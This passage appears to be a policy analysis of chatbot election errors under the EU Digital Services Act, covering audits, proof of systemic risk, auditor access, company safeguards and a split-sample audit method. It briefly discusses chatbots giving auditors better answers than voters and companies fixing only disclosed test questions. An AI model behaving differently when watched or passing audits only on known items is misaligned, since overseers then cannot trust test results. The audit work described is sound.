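If the 148 lost votes came evenly from all parties, the result would stay the same. If 60% came from one of two parties, that party would lose about 89 votes and the other 59, a net change of 30 votes in a million. That could decide a council seat but would rarely decide a national election. Even so, 148 people couldn't vote, and Article 34 refers to negative effects on electoral processes, not only on who wins.

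Wrong answers to neutral questions can still hurt one party more than another. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more outdated or wrong answers in Spanish than in English, so an American party with more Spanish-speaking supporters would lose more votes to such errors. Young people use chatbots more, which has a similar effect wherever age groups vote differently.

False stories about candidates are more one-sided, because an invented scandal damages one person and the chatbot is unlikely to invent a matching one for every opponent. In a test that the think tank Demos ran before the 2026 Scottish election, chatbots gave a wrong election date and wrong rules on voter ID, and invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal, according to the legal news site Local Government Lawyer. Demos collected the answers on a single day, so the test is weak evidence of how often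 this happens.

Voting advice probably carries the greatest risk of favouring some parties over others. Suppose 7% of a million voters ask a chatbot for help deciding how to vote, as in Scotland, a fifth of them get a poor match, and one in ten of those follow it. Then 1,400 votes would change, nearly ten times the number lost in the deadline example. If the chatbots all favoured the same one or two parties, as in the Dutch test, those changes would not cancel out. The last two shares are assumptions, but companies can't dismiss voting advice from chatbots as rare. When NPR pressed five chatbots for lists of candidates to vote for, four provided one, according to Bot Mutiny.

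### How much proof Article 34 requires

The DSA requires companies to assess "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on elections. It doesn't specify an error rate or number of misled voters at which a risk becomes systemic. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics complained about the vague definition of systemic risk in their 2023 report on Bing Chat.

On a precautionary reading of the Digital Services Act, the audits already prove enough to establish a risk to elections. Companies must assess risky features before launch, when nobody has been harmed yet, so it would make no sense for that duty to depend on measured harm. Under the recitals, harm that nobody can undo, such as a missed vote, also carries more weight. After three years of published audits, OpenAI can hardly argue that wrong election answers were unforeseeable. The potential scale also supports this reading, since about 360 million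 people could vote in the 2024 European election and, at the rates in the first example, they would receive roughly a million misleading answers.

One argument for requiring evidence of measured harm is that "systemic risk" would mean very little if it covered every mistake, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will make many. Another is that countermeasures such as blanket refusals have drawbacks, and Article 35 requires measures to be proportionate.

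Evidence that AI has damaged elections so far is limited. The National Democratic Institute wrote in January 2026 that the impact of generative AI had been "somewhat limited", with no systematic operations that had influenced an outcome. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, cite the view that its effects on the 2024 elections were "overblown", but also warn of greater damage to come. These judgements mostly concern deepfakes and influence campaigns, which leave public traces. The lack of known cases is less reassuring for chatbots, because no public trace remains when a private chat causes a voter to miss a deadline.

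The two readings are easier to reconcile if the proof needed depends on what the regulator wants from the company. The Commission needs only a plausible route to harm to require OpenAI to analyse election errors in its risk assessment, and the audits provide one. An assessment that ignored them would be open to challenge even if nobody could identify a voter who had lost a vote. The Commission fined Temu in May 2026 for a poor risk assessment, so a company can break the law by assessing its risks badly.

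Requiring a particular safeguard should take more evidence, in proportion to how much the safeguard burdens users. A handful of confirmed errors would justify requiring a link to the election authority beside every answer about deadlines, since the link would barely inconvenience anyone. Blocking all questions about parties would deprive voters of a lot of useful information. Before pressing for that, the Commission should know how often chatbots' answers to real users mislead, how many people receive them, and whether those people would do better with a search engine.

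A fine for inadequate safeguards should require the strongest evidence, and the audits don't provide it. They can show that errors continued after a company had been warned, as with Bing Chat's invented corruption stories, but not how many voters saw those errors. The Commission can order OpenAI to hand over the missing figures. If OpenAI had never counted the election questions it received or checked the answers, that would be good evidence of a poor risk assessment.

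## What auditors need from the companies

The Commission can order OpenAI to hand over figures on election questions, but the groups that run most of the audits can't. They depend on the access a company permits, the information it publishes and the questions it chooses to answer. In its guide for election observers, the National Democratic Institute says that technology companies' constructive engagement with election experts is limited. Companies could provide much of what auditors lack with little effort, but the DSA can compel them to provide only part of it.

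### Permission to test the real product

Auditors need companies to let them send automated questions to the chatbot apps. At present a company may treat such questions as an attack and block them or close the auditor's account. Auditors therefore have to choose between collecting a few hundred answers by typing questions into the apps by hand and collecting thousands through a developer interface that voters don't use.

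The extra traffic would cost almost nothing. AlgorithmWatch collected about 9,000 answers a day in 2024, while ChatGPT's search function alone has more than 150 million monthly users in the EU. Deciding who deserves an exemption would be harder, because spammers and rivals who want to train their own models on ChatGPT's answers would want one too. OpenAI already makes such decisions in computer security. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a programme that gives verified individuals access to advanced models for cyber defence, and free access for makers of voting systems. The statement mentions nothing comparable for people who test ChatGPT's answers to voters.

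The DSA may not help auditors much here. Article 40(12) doesn't clearly cover answers that a chatbot generates only when asked, and a research account under Article 40(4) would first need the Irish regulator's approval.

A company could remove most of the risk itself by offering a "safe harbour", a public promise not to sue researchers who test its product in good faith and not to suspend their accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to make this promise in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They considered the companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, partly because they are not independent of the companies' interests. For election audits, a company could make its promise conditional on auditors registering their accounts, keeping to a daily limit and reporting serious errors before publishing.

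Some current programmes do bring in outsiders. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions an alliance with 18 universities whose researchers try to make its systems fail. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) names three organisations that are helping it review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. But the companies chose these partners, and neither document describes how an election group they didn't choose could take part.

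Groups denied data by a company may be able to sue in their own country. Democracy Reporting International's *Report September 2025* (2025) says that a Berlin court ruled in May that it could hear DRI's data access case against X, even though X has its EU headquarters in Ireland. DRI calls this a precedent for the whole EU, and other groups can cite it, though courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

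When auditors use registered accounts, the company knows who is asking and could give them better answers than voters get. This is a practical concern, because Meta temporarily changed its algorithms during the 2020 election study. Auditors could check by typing a random 200 of their questions into ordinary accounts. At an error rate of 10%, a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the check would reveal only a large difference.

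### A record of changes and of what the app adds

A chatbot can change while an audit is under way, as Google's AI search results did during the States United study. With a dated log of changes to the model, the search function and any election filter, auditors would know which answers they can compare. Each entry could be one line, such as "election filter switched off in Germany", with the products and languages affected. A company presumably keeps such records for its own engineers, so sharing them would take little work.

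The DSA does not require companies to publish change logs for their chatbots. They must tell users about significant changes to their terms and conditions, but a company can switch off a filter without altering its terms. Vetted researchers can ask for the logs, though they would get them long after the vote.

Auditors who use the developer interface also need to know what the app adds to a user's prompt. In Copilot, that includes recent conversation history, according to Microsoft, and in the Claude app it includes standing instructions on political neutrality.

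The most useful remedy would be a setting in the developer interface that reproduces the consumer app, including its instructions, search and filters. Google could then no longer object that auditors' tests don't reflect the app. The setting would take some engineering. It would also let manipulators probe the filters automatically, so a company might limit it to registered auditors. A company could more easily publish a list of the app's features that the interface lacks. Article 40 lets regulators require a very large service to explain how its algorithmic systems work and how it tested them, but the explanation goes to the regulator rather than to civil society auditors.

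### Figures on what voters ask

Auditors have been guessing what voters ask chatbots and in which languages. If companies shared quarterly totals of election questions by country, language and topic, a small team could focus on the most common topics and languages. In Latvia, for example, the totals would show whether enough people ask in Russian to justify a second set of test questions.

A company has to sort conversations by subject to produce such totals, and Anthropic appears to have done part of this already. It says it based a set of 600 test prompts on "how people actually talk to Claude about elections", but its update gives no figures on how often they do. Under the DSA, vetted researchers could request the totals from a designated service, but the company does not have to publish them.

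### An answer before the vote

In the summer of 2024, Grok gave wrong information about ballot deadlines in nine American states. Officials from five of them wrote to X, which offered Grok to its paying subscribers. Fortune (2024) reports that Grok repeated the false information for ten days before X corrected it, and that the officials said it reached millions of people through social media. The Minnesota Secretary of State said that after the letter, X began sending people who asked about elections to the official website vote.gov.

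That change required a public letter from senior officials. A civil society group with the same evidence needs a named person at the company who can confirm an error and get it fixed within days. Someone has to be on duty for each election. This is a real expense for a company operating in 27 member states, though a modest one for OpenAI or Google.

Microsoft's *Canada is Heading into a Federal Election* describes an Elections Communications Hub that gives priority support to election authorities and political parties that are Microsoft customers, but it doesn't list auditors among the eligible groups. Article 12 of the DSA requires every intermediary service to give users a direct electronic contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools, but it doesn't require the company to answer an audit, let alone before polling day.

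The company should also say what it fixed. AlgorithmWatch ran a small retest of Bing Chat in 2023 but couldn't establish how broadly Microsoft's corrections applied. Microsoft could have issued a short notice saying whether it had changed the model, the search results or a filter, when, and in which languages. The DSA doesn't require such notices, although the Commission could ask for the same information during an inquiry.

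### The companies' own election measures

None of the five main chatbot companies offers all of this. Most of what they announced in 2026 concerns better information for voters in the United States. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared their statements in June. Of the first three companies in the table, Anthropic had published or updated its statement in April, and the other two have done so since June.

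| Company | Main measures | Countries named | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voting information from Democracy Works; live vote counts from the Associated Press (AP); its own political bias test | US; Brazil for vote counts only | Whether the information and official links appear |
| Anthropic | A banner linking to Democracy Works' TurboVote site; tests of bias, misuse and web search | US; Brazil planned | The bias test, using the published questions; whether the banner appears |
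| Google | Official voting data, Democracy Works data and AP results in its AI search features and Gemini | US | Whether the information appears in each product |
| Microsoft | No updated election statement by June; priority contact for authorities and parties | None for 2026 | Little beyond Copilot's answers |
| xAI | No clear election policy by June | None | Whether Grok endorses candidates |

The limits by country matter most for the DSA. OpenAI's statement covers elections around the world, but outside the US and Brazil the company promises only to keep improving web search and source links. The statement mentions no official data feed for a French voter who asks ChatGPT how to register. The American service relies on Democracy Works, which collects the information from state and local officials. OpenAI would need a similar supplier in each EU country to offer the same service there.

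Google's measures also reached its products at different times. On 9 September, Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) announced that Google was rolling out the official information across Search and the Gemini app. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), published the same day, said that the Gemini app would get it "soon", so an auditor who tested Gemini that week might not have seen the information.

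Anthropic gives outsiders the most material to check. It published the method and questions for its test of political even-handedness, so anyone can rerun the test and dispute the grading. Two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96%. In its election statement, OpenAI also mentions a bias test and calls itself a leader in the field, but gives no scores.

None of the figures in Anthropic's update measures how often Claude gives voters correct information. One test checks whether Claude refuses 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and helps with 300 legitimate ones. Another measured how often two models searched the web when given more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings. They did so 92% and 95% of the time. Anthropic concludes that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but a search can return an outdated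 page, and the model can misread a good one. In IFPG's October test, about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were faulty.

Bernard also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss some political topics as a fault in their bias tests. This gives the companies a reason to make their chatbots answer more often, while the Dutch data protection authority wants them to refuse voting advice. A chatbot that scores well on a company's test might therefore do poorly by a regulator's standard.

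### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

Some of these companies meet their critics through the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement between online platforms, advertisers, fact-checkers and civil society groups. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026) explains that since July 2025 auditors have checked yearly whether very large services keep their promises under the code, and that the code serves as a benchmark for the duty to reduce risks under Article 35.

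Standalone chatbots are largely absent from the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. *The Code*, on the code's website, lists 42 signatories as of 13 February 2025. Google signed for Search, YouTube and its advertising business, but not for the Gemini app, and Microsoft signed for Bing, LinkedIn and its advertising business, but not for the Copilot app. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the list. Neither is X, as The Star's *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025) noted at the time. In March 2026, a Commission spokesman put the number of signatories at 44, according to Gript.

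Two of the audit groups, DRI and AI Forensics, have signed the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. This gives them access to its rapid response system, which opens four weeks before a vote and closes a week after it. Under the rules on the Code's *Elections* page, signatories can flag urgent content, accounts or trends, and the platforms review them against their own policies. A platform doesn't have to act, and neither the Commission nor an election authority can flag anything.

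The system has worked reasonably well for social media. EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation, counted 18 notifications before the 2024 European election, all to Meta, YouTube or TikTok. The companies replied to all of them, and 12 led to full or partial removals or bans. X, which had left the Code, did not answer two of the four notifications EDMO sent it through a separate channel. In 2025 DRI flagged 606 inauthentic TikTok accounts around three elections, and TikTok removed 414.

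The system is much less useful for chatbots. In principle, DRI could use it to report a wrong election date in Google's AI Overviews or Bing's Copilot Search, since the companies signed for both search engines. It couldn't use it to report the same error in the Gemini app. Liberties tested ChatGPT and Gemini in Hungary on 23 and 24 March 2026, when the system should have been open for the Hungarian vote. But Liberties is not on the 2025 list of signatories, and the system covered neither app.

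The Code requires signatories to report relevant policy changes within 30 days of announcing or making them, which would solve a problem that the rapid response system doesn't address. A 30-day deadline is slow for a campaign but much faster than a yearly risk assessment.

The Commission can't force OpenAI to sign the code. Under the DSA's recitals, however, if a very large service refuses the Commission's invitation without explanation, the Commission may consider that refusal when deciding whether the service has broken the law. This gives OpenAI some reason to join after January 2027. AI companies have been willing to sign codes that help them meet a legal duty. The Commission reports that about 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, days before the corresponding duty took effect.

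But signing the Code doesn't commit a company to every measure in it. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that platforms dropped 31% of the measures they had accepted, shortly before the Code became part of the DSA framework. Bing went from 75 measures to 33. It left the commitment on AI systems, but auditors of election chatbots lost little because that commitment concerns manipulative practices more than wrong answers. They lost more when every platform abandoned the promise to fund and work with an independent body that would vet researchers. That body, rather than the companies, could have decided which auditors got access.

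LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as one reason for leaving several commitments, complaining that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague. This suggests that making cooperation with election auditors compulsory or auditable too early could give companies a reason to promise less, since they would face a negative audit for missing a promise.

### Reasons to keep a distance

Companies can reasonably cite privacy to withhold individual conversations, but privacy is a weak reason to withhold national totals. Trade secrecy may justify withholding the design of a search system or the exact text of a filter, but it hardly justifies concealing the date a company switched the filter off.

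The risk of helping manipulators is more serious. Someone who knows which words trigger a filter can avoid them, and a propagandist who knows which websites a chatbot relies on can try to place false stories there. Anthropic found that two of its latest models, with safeguards removed, completed more than half of the tasks in a simulated influence operation. Companies can reduce this risk by giving registered auditors the details and telling the public only that a filter exists and where it applies.

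There is also a political reason. Bernard notes that AI companies in the US face accusations from the right that their models are biased against conservatives, which makes any election work delicate. Publishing error rates by party could give these critics more material.

Auditors have reasons for caution too. If a company corrects only the answers it was shown and the auditor reuses the same questions, the next report will show an improvement that voters asking other questions don't get. Access also makes auditors dependent on the company. A group that has built its method around a special account might hesitate to publish results that could lead the company to withdraw it, and readers couldn't tell.

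DRI's record shows that a group can cooperate with companies and still criticize them. It co-chairs the Code's elections working group, in which companies take part, yet it published a report naming Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok for cutting their commitments. A group that relied on one company for its data would be in a weaker position to criticize that company, so auditors should take no money from the companies they test and should disclose any special access they get.

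### Disclosing some questions and holding back others

An auditor can work with a company and still find out whether its fixes also work on questions the company hasn't seen. The auditor writes 400 questions and divides them at random into two halves before collecting any answers. The auditor shows the company one half and keeps the other secret until after the election. The auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret list, which doesn't reveal the questions but lets anyone check later that they haven't changed.

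The work could follow this timetable:

1. **Six weeks before the vote,** the auditor asks all 400 questions and sends the company the disclosed half with the chatbot's answers.
2. **Within five working days,** the company says which errors it accepts and what it has changed or plans to change.
3. **Three weeks before the vote,** the auditor asks all 400 questions again, typing some of them into ordinary accounts.
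4. **Two weeks before the vote,** the auditor publishes the results for both halves along with the company's reply.

Suppose 20% of the answers in each half are wrong at first. If the disclosed half falls to 4% and the secret half stays at 19%, the company has corrected the examples and little else. If both fall to 8%, the chatbot has improved more generally. That improvement might still come from new pages on the web, so the company's notice of what it changed, and when, is useful. Testing other chatbots on the same days would also help, since new information online should improve them too.

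With 200 questions in the secret half, a standard test has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 20% to 10%. With 100, the chance is about 50%. DRI's lists of 10 to 22 questions would be far too short for this, but a small group could share the work with others that speak the same language.

Holding questions back raises an ethical problem, because the chatbot's answers to the secret half may contain an error that could keep someone from voting. The auditor should report such an error at once, but can describe the false fact without giving the wording of the question. For instance, if the chatbot says that voters living in Portugal can vote by post, the auditor can tell the company that they can't. The second round then tests whether the correction works for a wording that the company never saw.
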